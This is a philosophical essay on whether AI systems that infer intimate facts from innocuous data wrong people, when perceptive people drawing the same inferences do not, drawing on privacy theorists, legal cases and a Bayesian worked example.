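# Why perceptive people may infer intimate facts but AI systems arguably may not

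## The puzzle: the same inference drawn by a person and by a machine

People work out things about one another that nobody has told them. A doctor suspects an illness from the way a patient walks, and a friend guesses at a pregnancy from a refused glass of wine. Software now draws similar conclusions about personal traits from what people write, buy and photograph, a task computer scientists call attribute inference. Whether software can wrong someone by drawing a conclusion that would be blameless in a friend is a question in the ethics of privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Privacy* dates the first debates about privacy to the end of the nineteenth century, when people worried about photography and the tabloid press. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis responded by arguing for a right "to be let alone". They had in mind people who look at others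 or publish things about them. Inference requires neither, and theorists disagree about how far the older ideas apply to it.

Suppose a man has lost his job and told nobody in his family. At a family meal he drinks no wine, doesn't complain about his manager for the first time in years, and knows what is on television on Tuesday afternoons. His sister infers that he is out of work. Later that week he asks a chatbot for dinners that cost under two pounds a head, something hot to cook at noon on a weekday, and the rules on paying rent late. The chatbot's answer includes a line about budgeting between jobs, although he had not mentioned a job.

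*Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018) uses a version of the meal in which the sister has lost her job. The chatbot half is realistic too. In April 2026 The Straits Times invented a user called Marcus, wrote everyday questions he might ask, and gave only those questions to Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. All three correctly inferred many of his traits, including his job, age and emotional state. Journalists who write questions with a character in mind may include more clues than a real person would, but in 2024 researchers at ETH Zurich had already reported accuracy of up to 85 per cent on conversational text.

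Few people would say that the sister did anything wrong. People have objected more when software draws this kind of inference. In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. It scanned the public tweets of everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter and sent the subscriber an alert when someone seemed to be "going through a tough time". Samaritans did not tell the people whose tweets it scanned or ask for their consent. The charity said that privacy was not an issue because all the tweets were public. Within a couple of days there was a petition against the app, and nine days after the launch Samaritans took it offline for good. Nobody would have petitioned against a friend who read the same tweets and began to worry. But Radar, unlike the friend, covered everyone on a list, ran all the time and reported to somebody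 else, and the anger alone does not show which of these differences people minded.

### What counts as inferring

To infer something about a person is to use facts already at hand to reach a conclusion that nobody stated. Noticing is inference that a person makes in the ordinary course of dealing with someone, without spying or special equipment.

An intimate fact is a fact about health, sexuality, belief, money, feelings or relationships, of the kind that people usually share when and with whom they choose. Unemployment counts, even though everyday English keeps "intimate" for matters closer to the body; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the word's erotic connotations. An intimate fact need not be secret. The encyclopedia's example is medical data, which are private although many people in a health system know them. Similarly, the man's former manager knows that he has no job.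 But when his sister guesses, the man loses the choice of telling her himself.

Data are innocuous if their subject would not mind others having them in isolation. In *Sherlock Holmes's Evil Twin*, the computer scientists Friedland, Maier and colleagues consider someone who is in Paris and wants to keep that quiet. She knows not to post a picture of the Eiffel Tower, but she may post a photograph of a companion that shows no trace of Paris. If he has just announced his whereabouts on Twitter, anyone who combines the two posts can infer where she is. Solow-Niederman (2022), in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy*, argues that machine learning makes such inferences impossible to guard against, because seemingly irrelevant data can yield insights and nobody can anticipate which data need protection. By contrast, a man who has known his sister for forty years has a fair idea of what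 she will notice.

Spying is one of several ways of learning things that are closely related to inference, but it can happen without any inference. Munch's *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* describes a man who hides a camera in another man's house and never watches the footage. He has collected evidence but concluded nothing from it. The sister did reach a conclusion, and she did so without opening or hiding anything.

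Being told a fact is also different from inferring it. If a colleague of the brother's tells the sister the news, the colleague may have broken a confidence, but the sister has not had to reason. Because inference needs no informant, *Inference, Abuse, and the Limits of Privacy Law*, an article in the California Law Review, treats it as a separate way to cause harm, one that requires no new disclosure by the person harmed.

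Recall causes more confusion with chatbots. If the man typed "I've been made redundant" last month and the system stored the sentence, it is recalling what he said when it mentions his redundancy today. A system can also store a conclusion it inferred, in which case the inference happened once and every later mention is recall.

Inferring also differs from knowing. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1975 article on privacy nearly everyone in this debate responds to, held that nobody violates a man's right to privacy by "simply knowing something about him". Munch explains that this sounds right because knowledge is a state, while violating a right is an act. On his account, the act in question is inquiry, which requires both wanting the answer to a question and taking steps towards it. Drawing inferences can be one of those steps. So the sister who spends the meal testing her suspicion is inquiring,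 while the sister who simply has the thought over dessert is not, though both infer.

### One calculation for both

Bayes' rule is a formula for how strongly a set of clues supports a conclusion. Suppose that 2 per cent of people in some population are pregnant, and that one of them, a guest at dinner, yawns all evening, leaves the soft cheese and refuses the wine. How likely is she to be pregnant?

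The calculation starts from odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. For a 2 per cent chance, the odds are 0.02 divided by 0.98, still about 0.02. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how common the clue is among pregnant people divided by how common it is among everyone else. If 30 per cent of pregnant guests yawn all evening and 10 per cent of the others do, the ratio is 3. If 40 per cent of pregnant guests leave the cheese and 50 per cent refuse the wine, against 10 per cent of the others in each case, those ratios are 4 and 5. One multiplies the odds by a clue's ratio to take that clue into account. One divides the odds by one plus the odds to turn them back into a probability.

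| After | Multiply by | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clues | | 0.020 | 2% |
| Yawning | 3 | 0.061 | 6% |
| Cheese | 4 | 0.245 | 20% |
| Wine | 5 | 1.22 | 55% |

Counting people gives the same answer. Of 10,000 guests, 200 are pregnant, and 12 of those show all three clues (30 per cent of 40 per cent of 50 per cent of 200). Of the other 9,800, one in a thousand shows all three, or about 10 guests. So 12 of the roughly 22 guests who show all three clues are pregnant.

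The refused wine is the strongest clue, but alone it would have raised the probability of pregnancy only to about 9 per cent. Innocuous data add up to an intimate fact when they are combined. Even then, three decent clues make pregnancy only a little more likely than not, because so few people were pregnant to begin with.

Multiplying is valid only if the clues are independent both among pregnant guests and among the rest. Within each group, knowing that someone left the cheese must not change the chance that she refused the wine. Suppose everyone who leaves the cheese also refuses the wine. The refusal then adds no information, and the right answer is 20 per cent. Multiplying by 5 for the wine would count the same evidence twice and give 55 per cent. The possibility of a stomach bug can lead to a similar overestimate, since a bug can produce all three clues in a guest who is not pregnant.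 Dependence can also make the result too low, as when the clues hardly ever coincide except in pregnancy.

People don't multiply likelihood ratios over dinner, and a chatbot needn't have been programmed to do so either. The Straits Times explains that a chatbot learns in training which word choices are statistically associated with which backgrounds and emotional states. The arithmetic is a standard for how well the evidence supports the conclusion, and both the sister and the chatbot can meet it or fall short of it, for instance by counting the same evidence twice.

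Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, makes a similar point using logic instead of odds. A doctor learns from Smith that Smith is on dialysis, knows that people on dialysis have failing kidneys, and concludes in his head that Smith's kidneys are failing. A data scientist learns from his neighbour Jones what pickup truck Jones drives, and his computer uses a correlation between such trucks and voting Republican to infer how Jones votes. Both inferences combine a fact about a man with a generalisation to reach a further fact about him. If the computer's inference wrongs Jones but the doctor's does not wrong Smith, the form of the reasoning does not explain the difference.

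### Three claims that cannot all be true

The meal and the chatbot conversation supplied different clues. To make the pair exact, let the man send his sister the same three questions by text message, about cheap dinners, weekday lunches and late rent. She and the chatbot now have the same material, he gave it to both of them freely, and they reach the same conclusion. Three claims about such a pair each look plausible:

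- (a) A perceptive person who works out an intimate fact from what has properly come before her violates no right.
- (b) An AI system that works out the same fact from the same material sometimes does violate a right.
- (c) Two inferences can differ in this way only if the fact inferred differs or the two reasoners obtained their premises differently.

If we reject (a), ordinary attentiveness starts to look like an offence. The reaction to Radar supports (b), as does the worry in Tech Policy Press' *AI privacy and the hidden architecture of harm from inference* that users can ask to see, correct or delete a piece of data but can neither foresee nor control a model's ability to generate sensitive conclusions about them. The case for (c) is that if two parties hold the same evidence, obtained it honestly and reach the same conclusion, it is hard to see what else a wrong could consist in.

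Yet the three claims conflict. By (b), a machine sometimes violates a right by drawing an inference. By (a), a person who drew the same conclusion from the same material would not. The two inferences then differ morally even though the inferred fact and the way of getting the premises are the same, which (c) rules out. Rejecting any one of the claims would resolve the conflict, and the main positions in the literature differ over which to reject.

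Rumbold and Wilson reject (a). Their argument relies on waiver, which is giving up a right on purpose, so that others no longer owe the matching duty. The man waived any claim over his questions about lentils when he sent them. But he did not mean to reveal that he is out of work, so he did not waive his right over that fact, and a sister who knows he is hiding something and sets about deducing it infringes that right. They accept that Sherlock Holmes also infringes a right when he deduces a rare illness from the party stories of an actress called Annabel. But they add that the duty lapses when someone cannot help seeing the answer, and that an infringement can be justified, for instance if the sister's discovery would let the family support her brother.

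Mainz rejects (b). His Inference Principle says that inferring something from legitimately obtained information never violates privacy rights, and he applies it to both Tom's mind and Tim's computer. A company may still have collected its data wrongly or used its conclusions wrongfully. But on this view, someone who objects to the inference itself, when the data were legitimately obtained, is objecting to the wrong thing.

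That leaves (c), which Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity gives a reason to drop. The theory treats privacy as information flowing by the norms of the setting in which it was shared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information concerns, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes. A sister and a company's system are different recipients, and that could matter even when everything mentioned in (c) is equal. Kirsten Martin and Nissenbaum found in a survey that people's reactions to the sharing of health information varied a good deal depending on whether it went to a physician or an advertiser. But the survey concerned information that somebody passes on, and extending the result to information that the recipient works out requires a further argument.

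Other critics of (c) point to the number of people affected, to lasting records or to what a system can do with its conclusions.

A defender of (c) can reply to all of them that the man wrote to the chatbot to get recipes, so a system that uses his questions to profile him did not obtain them properly for that purpose. This reply has some force. But if "obtained differently" covers every difference of purpose and recipient, then almost anything that distinguishes a sister from a machine becomes a difference in how they got their premises, and (c) is defensible only because it no longer excludes much. The claim is substantive if it concerns only whether the reasoner got the premises by permission or by intrusion, deceit or theft.

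### Changing one feature at a time

Anyone who rejects (c) needs to explain what the further difference is. One way to look for it is to keep the clues and the conclusion the same, change one feature of whoever draws the inference, and see whether the moral judgement changes. The obvious features to vary are how many people the reasoner draws such conclusions about, how accurate it is, how long it remembers, and what power it has to act.

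The test can start with the sister and change one feature of her case at a time. She could always be right, run the same reasoning on a million strangers who have sent her their questions, record her conclusion in a permanent file, or own the flat her brother rents. The test can also start with the chatbot and remove features until it serves one user, is right about as often as a sister, forgets everything when the conversation closes and can do nothing except answer. If this reduced chatbot still seems to wrong the man, none of the four features explains why, and the problem may be the inference itself or the fact that a machine makes it.

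Mainz applies a short version of this test to a social network that infers people's politics from their friends. He thinks the network's scale and sometimes greater accuracy than a person's make "no principled difference", because everyone makes such guesses about acquaintances.

His argument considers the features one at a time, but they may matter only in combination. Memory alone changes little about the sister's case, since people ordinarily remember what they infer. Owning her brother's flat changes little if she forgets the inference by morning. If she owns the flat and remembers, he has reason to fear what she concluded in March when his lease comes up for renewal in October. Adding the features to her case one at a time would have suggested that neither memory nor power matters. Removing them one at a time from the chatbot's case has the opposite weakness. Taking one away may leave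 the judgement unchanged because the other three are enough to sustain it, so that feature seems irrelevant when it was only unnecessary in that case.

Four features, each either present or absent, give sixteen combinations. The sister has none of the features and the full system has all four. Adding one feature to the sister gives four more cases, and removing one from the system gives another four. This leaves out the six cases with exactly two features, though at least one legal proposal depends on such a pair. In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue for a new data protection right against "high risk inferences". One kind is a prediction or opinion that is hard to verify but that somebody still uses in an important decision. That description excludes a shaky guess that nobody acts on and a decision based on something easy to check.

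## What clinicians, detectives and friends may infer

Under claim (a), perceptive people may infer intimate facts from information properly available to them. Yet people expect perceptive friends and strangers to hold back in various ways, and some professions have written rules to this effect. These norms might restrict inferring a fact, saying it, or acting on it. The permission is as broad as (a) states only if none of them restricts inferring. Otherwise, the sister is less free to infer than the contrast between her and the chatbot requires.

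### Discretion as a duty not to know

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906), in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies*, thought that discretion restricts what people may infer about each other. As he describes it, discretion requires an acquaintance to leave a person's deliberate secrets alone and also to refrain from finding out anything else the person has not positively revealed. He compares a person's inner life to private property and holds that whoever enters it out of curiosity violates the person.

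He compares the maxim that one may know what another does not conceal with the maxim that one may not know what the other does not reveal. The two conflict over everything that people neither hide nor announce, and much inference relies on such things. The brother, for example, neither hid his knowledge of Tuesday afternoon television nor offered it as news about his job.

Simmel argues that indiscretion by thought alone can be "quite as violent, and morally quite as unjustifiable, as listening at keyholes". He has in mind someone who seizes on every unguarded word, keeps probing what a tone of voice meant, and works out what a blush at the mention of a name gives away. People generally assume, he says, that they may know whatever they can learn by observation and reflection, provided they use no illegal means. Such an observer breaks no outward rule, since he uses only his own mind, but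 Simmel objects that he exploits another person's defencelessness and lack of foresight.

He allows for practical need. An employer taking on a servant may "trace out" or "combine" everything in the servant's past and temperament relevant to the decision, and the servant may do the same with the employer. Combining facts in this way is inference. How much people may find out about someone depends on how much they will rely on that person. A merchant selling grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay, but a merchant choosing a business partner needs to know the partner's morals and whether he is daring or prudent.

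Simmel also concedes that people often cannot help drawing conclusions about others, because a conclusion can come too suddenly for even the best intentions to prevent it. Since the same inference may be both forbidden and unavoidable, he doubts that any general norm can fix the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable inference, and he leaves much of the decision to individual responsibility.

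His position challenges (a), but less than the line about keyholes suggests. The man who studies blushes is conducting an inquiry in Munch's sense, but a sister to whom the thought merely occurs is not. So one could accept the verdict on the man and still keep (a) for conclusions that come unbidden. The permission would become doubtful when someone with no particular need to know makes a sustained effort to deduce the fact. A fair comparison with machines would have to respect that difference. Software built to extract people's secrets is like the man who studies blushes, while a chatbot that happens to draw a conclusion when helping with a recipe is arguably closer to the sister.

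### Noticing without letting on

Later writers on the subject paid more attention to what people show than to what they know. The sociologist Erving Goffman observed in 1963 that strangers passing in the street look at one another just enough to avoid a collision, without staring. He called this civil inattention. Bergmann and Peräkylä (2024), in *The social organization of (in-)attention*, add the example of a crowded lift, where passengers turn their heads to the wall or study the floor indicator. Goffman described similar behaviour towards people with a visible disfigurement or a condition such as Tourette syndrome. Those who meet them act as if they had noticed nothing, and both sides keep up the pretence.

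Pretending not to have noticed something makes sense only if one has noticed it. Civil inattention therefore restricts staring to gather evidence and letting on what one has noticed, but not inference itself. Suppose two passengers on a bus each see a stranger's hands tremble and suspect Parkinson's disease. If one looks away and the other stares until he is sure, only the one who stares breaks the norm, though both have made an inference.

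Kidwell and Reynolds draw a related distinction in their study of how people look at what others are looking at. They call an abrupt glance at something that has just caught someone's attention "noticing", and a sustained gaze "watching". People join freely in noticing, but whether they may watch depends on who they are, whether they belong to the group, and what there is to see. Both terms describe eye movements, not inference, but the pattern is similar to the one in Simmel's examples, where people tolerate a passing glance but set conditions on persistence.

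Such norms apply more widely in some places than in others. Bergmann and Peräkylä treat civil inattention as a modern, urban ritual and contrast city dwellers with members of small communities, who pay curious or anxious attention to strangers. Anyone who appeals to "what we let people notice" is appealing to a convention that developed over time.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel described a different convention in *Concealment and Exposure* (1998), that of leaving many known things unacknowledged, and thought that civilised life depends on it. A Metapsychology review of his later book of the same name says the essay's context was the public's rapt interest in every detail of President Clinton's sexual encounters with Monica Lewinsky. In one of Nagel's examples, a critic who has published an unfavourable review meets the book's author at a party. Neither mentions the review, and they talk a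 little stiffly about real estate. If either brought it up, they would have to respond to it together and would probably quarrel. Leaving it unmentioned lets each think what he likes and the party go on.

Nagel's convention restricts what people say, but it leaves room for hints. He cites Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl*, in which Maggie lets her husband see a broken bowl so that he realizes she knows about his affair, though they never discuss it. By this standard, the sister could behave well by paying for a few dinners and never saying why. It would have been tactless for the chatbot to write a line about budgeting between jobs, but a chatbot that drew the same conclusion and wrote only about lentils would have done nothing wrong.

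But silence has a different effect when people don't know what has been inferred about them. The author at the party knows that the critic knows, while the man asking a chatbot about cheap dinners has no idea what it has inferred, and he won't find out if it only answers his questions. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court gave a reason to care about this in a 1983 ruling on the national census, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. It said that people who cannot tell what others know about them may be less free to make their own plans and decisions. Nagel's defence of silence is strongest where everyone already knows what everyone knows. Elsewhere, silence from a sister, as much as from a chatbot, spares a person embarrassment but also leaves him unaware of what is known about him.

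### Clinicians

A doctor who declined to infer would be failing at her job. Patients consent to her reasoning about them when they ask for care, and that consent is usually broader than the complaint. If a man comes in about a rash and the doctor sees finger-shaped bruises on his arm, few people would want her to avoid considering that someone had grabbed him. Medical ethics does require specific consent for some tests, such as genetic ones, but those gather new evidence, and a doctor needs no separate consent to form a suspicion from what she has already seen. She owes patients confidentiality about her conclusions, and the exceptions, such as the duty to warn someone a patient has threatened, concern what she must do after reaching them.

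Clinicians have less permission to voice their inferences outside the consulting room. In 1964 the American magazine *Fact* asked more than 12,000 psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president, was psychologically fit for the office. Of the roughly 2,400 who replied, 1,189 said that he was not, and some diagnosed him without having met him. Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now called the Goldwater Rule. Under the rule, psychiatrists may discuss psychiatric matters in general with the public, but it is unethical for them to offer a professional opinion about a public figure without having examined the person and obtained proper authorisation to speak.

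The Goldwater Rule restricts only what psychiatrists say publicly, so a psychiatrist who watches a televised debate and privately concludes that a candidate has a personality disorder has not broken it. The rule requires an examination, which guards against error, and authorisation, which is needed even when the opinion is certainly right. A psychiatrist who has treated a senator for ten years and knows exactly what is wrong with him still may not announce it without authorisation. In *The Goldwater Rule* (2018), Scott Lilienfeld, Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam argue against the examination requirement because an interview is not always better evidence than the long public record of a politician's behaviour. If they are right, concerns about accuracy give the rule less support, and the case for it depends more on the need for authorisation.

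Sometimes people object to a clinician's silence instead. In October 2021 Nadia Popovici, who was about to go to medical school, sat behind the visiting team's bench at an ice hockey game in Seattle and saw an irregular mole on the neck of Brian Hamilton, the team's assistant equipment manager. She typed a message on her phone saying the mole might be cancerous and held the phone against the glass until he read it. He had a doctor look at the mole, which turned out to be a melanoma. Hamilton thanked her publicly, and nobody suggested that she had been wrong to look.

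Doctors have long disagreed about whether to warn a stranger who shows signs of disease, and *The Lancet* ran an essay on "passer-by diagnosis" in 2008. A warning causes only brief embarrassment and may catch a melanoma early, when it is usually curable. But the doctor hasn't examined the stranger and may frighten them over a harmless blemish. The stranger may also know already, or prefer not to know. The case for speaking is weaker still if a sign on someone's face points to an untreatable inherited disease, because the warning then gives them little to act on.

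All these considerations bear on whether to speak. Nobody proposes that a dermatologist should stop recognising moles when she leaves the clinic, and she probably couldn't. Who is told also matters a great deal. Popovici told the man himself something he could use, while *Fact* told its readers something about Goldwater, who had not asked and learned nothing from it that he needed to know. A norm that treated both as unauthorised diagnosis would ignore most of the differences between them.

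### Detectives

Police work involves drawing inferences about people, often against their wishes. In American law, an important limit on how officers do this is the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court justices disagreed about whether an inference can count as such a search or excuse one.

William Elliott, an agent of the Department of the Interior, suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his home in Florence, Oregon. Indoor growers typically need powerful lamps, which give off heat. At 3.20 one morning in January 1992, Elliott and a colleague pointed a thermal imager at the house from a car across the street. The roof over the garage and one side wall were hotter than the rest of the building and much warmer than the neighbouring homes. Elliott concluded that Kyllo was using halide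 lights to grow marijuana. A magistrate issued a search warrant based on the image, informants' tips and utility bills, and agents found more than 100 plants.

Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, stressed that the machine had measured only heat on the outside of the walls. A neighbour might have learned something similar by watching snow melt faster on one part of the roof. The agents had deduced whatever they believed about the inside of the house, and Stevens found it "quite absurd" to call their thought processes searches. He accused the majority of assuming, for the first time in the Court's history, that an inference can violate the Fourth Amendment.

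Justice Scalia, writing for the five-justice majority, took Stevens to mean that an inference can shield a search, and replied that such a rule would excuse almost any device. Somebody has to interpret the output even of radar that sees through walls. In an earlier case, *United States v. Karo*, police had inferred from a hidden beeper's signal that a can of ether was inside a house, and the Court had still held that they had carried out an unlawful search. Stevens answered in a footnote that he had claimed only that an inference cannot itself be a search, not that it shields one. Scalia replied in another footnote that if the dissent meant only that, "we certainly agree".

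The majority condemned the measurement. Under its rule, the government conducts a search when it uses a device that is not in general public use to learn details of a home that it could otherwise have learned only by going in, whatever reasoning comes afterwards. So no judge on the Court held that drawing a conclusion is a search, and the majority added that drawing a conclusion does not make up for the way one got the premises. This is close to the thinking behind (c), which also gives weight to how the reasoners got their premises. The outcome of the appeal fits as well, because the U.S. Supreme Court took away the image as a premise and sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the tips and the bills would have justified a warrant without it.

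The ruling is a limited guide to inference in general, for two reasons. Scalia treated every detail of a home as intimate, down to the rug in the hall, so his rule protects a place and doesn't much help with facts people reveal about themselves in conversation. Stevens pointed out that a protection tied to devices "not in general public use" would fade as the devices spread and the threat to privacy grew. Anyone could already rent a thermal imager by telephone from half a dozen companies. Under such a test, a tool as common as a chatbot would soon count as ordinary. Later cases on location tracking also raised the question of whether many individually lawful observations can add up to a search.

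The law is stricter about acting on an inference than about making one. However confident Elliott was about the lights, he could not go in until a magistrate agreed that the evidence was good enough. Private detectives work for clients and not for the government, so the Fourth Amendment does not bind them. They can face claims for invading someone's privacy, but the four kinds of invasion that the legal scholar William Prosser identified in 1960 do not include concluding something from what one has lawfully seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the four as intrusion, public disclosure of embarrassing facts, publicity that puts someone in a false light, and use of someone's likeness for gain.

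### Friends

One influential account of why privacy matters seems to count against friends who infer intimate facts. Charles Fried argued in *Privacy* (1968) that intimacy means sharing information about oneself that one does not share with everyone and has the right not to share with anyone. In his metaphor, privacy supplies the "moral capital" that people spend on friendship and love. James Rachels argued in *Why Privacy Is Important* (1975) that control over who knows what lets people maintain different kinds of relationships. Two close friends talk differently when a casual acquaintance joins them, and if they could never be alone, they might not remain close for long. Julie Inness's *Privacy, Intimacy, and Isolation* likewise values privacy because it protects a realm for intimate relations.

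If intimacy rests on chosen disclosure, a friend who infers a private fact takes away the other person's chance to share it. The brother may have planned to tell his sister first, as a mark of trust, and after the meal he can't. This matters even more in the friendships Simmel described. He thought modern people tend to have one friend for intellectual company and another for shared religion, and that each friend should keep out of the parts of life the friendship doesn't cover. For example, a man may be dismayed if his chess partner learns his bank balance.

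Yet many people are relieved when a friend works something out and saves them from having to say it. Simmel thought that full mutual understanding always takes a good deal of "divination". A friend who only ever knew what she had been told would seem obtuse. Between people who are close, failing to infer something can be a failure of attention. Bergmann and Peräkylä reproduce part of a couple-therapy session in which a wife says that she and her husband don't understand each other. As part of what has gone wrong, she says it took her eighteen years to notice that he could laugh while he was "boiling inside".

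The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman made a related objection to Fried and Rachels in 1976. People tell a psychoanalyst things they would not tell a lover, yet this does not make them intimate with the analyst. Reiman argued that sharing is intimate because it happens between people who care about each other. On his view, a friend's inference need not reduce closeness, because closeness never consisted in passing on information. His objection succeeds against the idea that disclosure is enough for intimacy, but it is weaker against Rachels, who can still say that people need some control over what others know to have different kinds of relationships.

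Mutual exposure doesn't seem enough to explain why the brother might welcome his sister's noticing but resent the same conclusion from a man who happened to overhear his telephone calls on a train. His sister has let him see as much of her life as she sees of his, so her discovery doesn't put him at a disadvantage. But a nosy neighbour may be just as exposed to him, and he would not welcome the neighbour's deductions. A therapist reveals almost nothing about herself, yet clients pay for her deductions.

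Affection explains more about why friends and relatives may infer intimate facts. A sister who makes such a guess is usually concerned, and she may offer money. But affection from the wrong person, such as an infatuated stranger, makes the guess worse.

The third feature is answerability. The brother can ask his sister how she found out. He can tell her that she has it wrong, or make her promise not to tell their mother, and if she breaks the promise he can hold it against her for years. He can do none of this to the man on the train, who gets off at the next station. Unlike the other two features, answerability also extends to the professions. A patient can complain about a doctor to a licensing board, and a defendant can challenge a detective's evidence in court, though neither the doctor nor the detective needs to feel any affection or reveal anything in return. But answerability isn't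 enough to make an inference welcome either. A manager who answers to employment law may still be the last person a pregnant employee wants to notice her pregnancy.

These features all help to explain why some discoveries are welcome, but a discovery can be unwelcome without wronging anyone. If the man on the train can't help overhearing the conversation, concludes that the brother is out of work and goes back to his newspaper, he has nothing to apologise for. Strangers therefore seem to be as free to notice such things as the sister is. She has more freedom to speak and to help, and more to lose if she misuses what she knows.

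### Where an AI assistant fits

An AI assistant can resemble a clinician, a detective or a friend at different moments. A user who describes a cough and asks what it might be has asked for an inference about his health, as a patient does. That permission doesn't obviously extend to inferring facts about his health from a request for recipes. It is also less clear that the assistant has a clinician's duties. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in July 2025 that conversations with ChatGPT lacked the legal privilege that protects what people tell a doctor or a therapist. A company can promise confidentiality, but its users cannot report a chatbot to a medical board.

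An ordinary AI assistant has no public task of investigating anyone, so it lacks the detective's licence to infer intimate facts. If the police used an assistant to analyse evidence, their licence and duties would cover its use.

For the man with the cheap dinners, a friend is the closest comparison. He gave the chatbot his questions freely, and if even a stranger may notice what they reveal, the chatbot seems as entitled as anyone to notice it. But he cannot see into its life in return, as he could with a friend, and he cannot make it sorry for misusing what it infers. If anyone is accountable to him for how the conclusion is used, it is the company. A defender of the chatbot could reply that an assistant hardly needs a duty to keep confidences if it forgets everything when the conversation ends and has nobody to tell. That reply is fair for the reduced chatbot with no memory and no power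 to act, but it does not apply to a system that stores what it concludes.

| Role | What licenses the inference | Duties that come with it | Does an ordinary AI assistant have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | The patient's consent to care | Competence, confidentiality, using the conclusion for the patient's good | The licence, when a user asks about his health; not the professional duties |
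| Detective | A task of investigating, and evidence lawfully obtained | Getting a warrant where the law requires one; justifying the evidence in court | Neither |
| Friend | What the other person says and does in the ordinary course of the friendship | Tact, keeping confidences, answering for what she does with the knowledge | The licence, for what a user freely tells it; not the duties, except any that the company takes on |

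## The view that inferring from properly obtained facts wrongs no one

The simplest way to treat the sister and the chatbot alike is to let both draw inferences. People constantly infer intimate facts about one another, often without meaning to, so a rule against it would be nearly impossible to obey. If the sister may conclude from three text messages that her brother is out of work, then anyone who wants to forbid the chatbot from drawing the same conclusion must object to how it got the messages or to what happens afterwards. Mainz defends this position and deliberately extends it to machine learning.

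### The Inference Principle

Under Mainz's Inference Principle, an agent who obtains information legitimately can infer anything she wants from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. "Legitimately" means that she did nothing morally wrong to get the information, whether or not it is good evidence. The principle covers all kinds of agents, not only individuals. It concerns only privacy rights, so an inference might still be wrong for another reason.

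Tom, the doctor in the dialysis example, knows about Smith's treatment because Smith chose to tell him over the phone and sent photographs of himself connected to the machine. Tom knows from a medical textbook what dialysis implies about a patient's kidneys. Smith doesn't know this, so he doesn't realize what he has revealed, and he may not want Tom to know it. Mainz thinks Tom still violates none of Smith's rights by making the inference, and few people would disagree.

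Tim, the data scientist, knows about his neighbour Jones's pickup truck because Jones is proud of it and often bores him with its technical details. Tim wants to know how trivial facts about voters correlate with their politics, so he trains a model on large public databases. He then applies it to Jones and gets a probability of, say, 85 per cent that Jones votes Republican. The prediction is correct, but Jones didn't want Tim to know and had no idea that his truck was a clue.

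Mainz thinks it doesn't matter that a computer did Tim's reasoning for him. Jones volunteered the facts about the truck, Tim was entitled to use the databases, and the computer used nothing else. By the same reasoning, a chatbot may infer from a man's questions about cheap dinners that he has lost his job, if the company obtained both the questions and its training data legitimately.

Tim's case is a mild example of machine inference, however. He asks about one man, tells nobody and does nothing with the answer, so his case resembles the reduced chatbot more than the full system. It is therefore a good test of whether inferring by machine is wrong in itself, but we can learn little from it about what companies do with millions of profiles.

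One of Mainz's arguments also fits Tom better than Tim. He writes that information is "closed under entailment", and concludes that someone who waives a right over some information also waives it over anything inferred from it. Smith's kidney failure follows from the two things Tom knew. But Jones's truck implies only that he probably votes Republican, because some owners of such trucks vote differently. So if Tim has done nothing wrong, entailment can't be the whole reason.

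### Thomson's view of the right to privacy

Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* (1975) opens by remarking that nobody seems to have a very clear idea what the right is. Michael Green's Pomona College lecture notes, *Thomson on privacy*, set out her "simplifying hypothesis" that the right to privacy is made up of parts of other rights, chiefly rights over property and one's own person. Those rights rule out certain ways of finding things out, such as torture, threats, spying, or pointing an X-ray device at someone's house.

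Thomson's main example is a picture whose owner has a right that others not look at it. He waives that right if he invites people to look, makes them look, or lets them. She held that he also waives it if he absentmindedly leaves the picture where people would have trouble avoiding it, or where nobody could be expected to know it belonged to anyone. She did not discuss inference, but Rumbold and Wilson, who reject her view, point out that her reasoning also seems to apply to whatever a viewer can infer from the picture. From a school photograph, for instance, someone might guess which school the owner went to and how happy he was there.

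Thomson's most helpful claim for Mainz is that nobody has a right that others not know a particular fact. Jones has a right that Tim not break into his house to read his letters. But on Thomson's view, Jones never had a right that Tim not know how Jones votes, so he had no such right to waive when he talked about his truck.

Thomson also thought that acquaintances who share personal information about someone violate none of his rights, provided they learned it without violating any right and break no confidence in passing it on. An objection in the notes from Pomona College is that she had earlier allowed that people might have a right not to be caused distress, which bad enough gossip could violate. Thomson would presumably let the sister tell their mother about the lost job. Mainz's principle is narrower, since it covers only making the inference, not telling others.

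Most theorists do not share Thomson's starting point. According to *The right to privacy unveiled*, perhaps most of those who reject her reduction understand privacy as a right of control, and Jones has plainly lost some control over who knows his politics. Mainz tries to remain neutral between theories of privacy, but he admits that his argument may require some of them to change, and a control theorist can fairly ask why theirs should.

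### Can legitimate steps add up to a wrong?

Mainz's main reason is that unobjectionable steps from an unobjectionable situation can't lead to anything objectionable. He compares this with Robert Nozick's theory of property, in which even a very unequal distribution of goods is just if it arose from a just one by just steps. Likewise, Jones's wish that Tim not know how he votes doesn't settle whether Tim wronged him, because that depends on how Tim came to know.

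Nozick's theory is controversial, partly because so many actual holdings originated in theft or conquest. Nozick replied that such injustices should be redressed, and Mainz concedes that companies may have obtained much of their data illegitimately. Mainz also thinks his principle is easier to accept than Nozick's. Many people find great inequality of wealth unjust however it arose, but hardly anyone finds it unjust that one person knows a lot about Smith and another knows nothing. Tom's knowledge also doesn't prevent others from learning the same facts.

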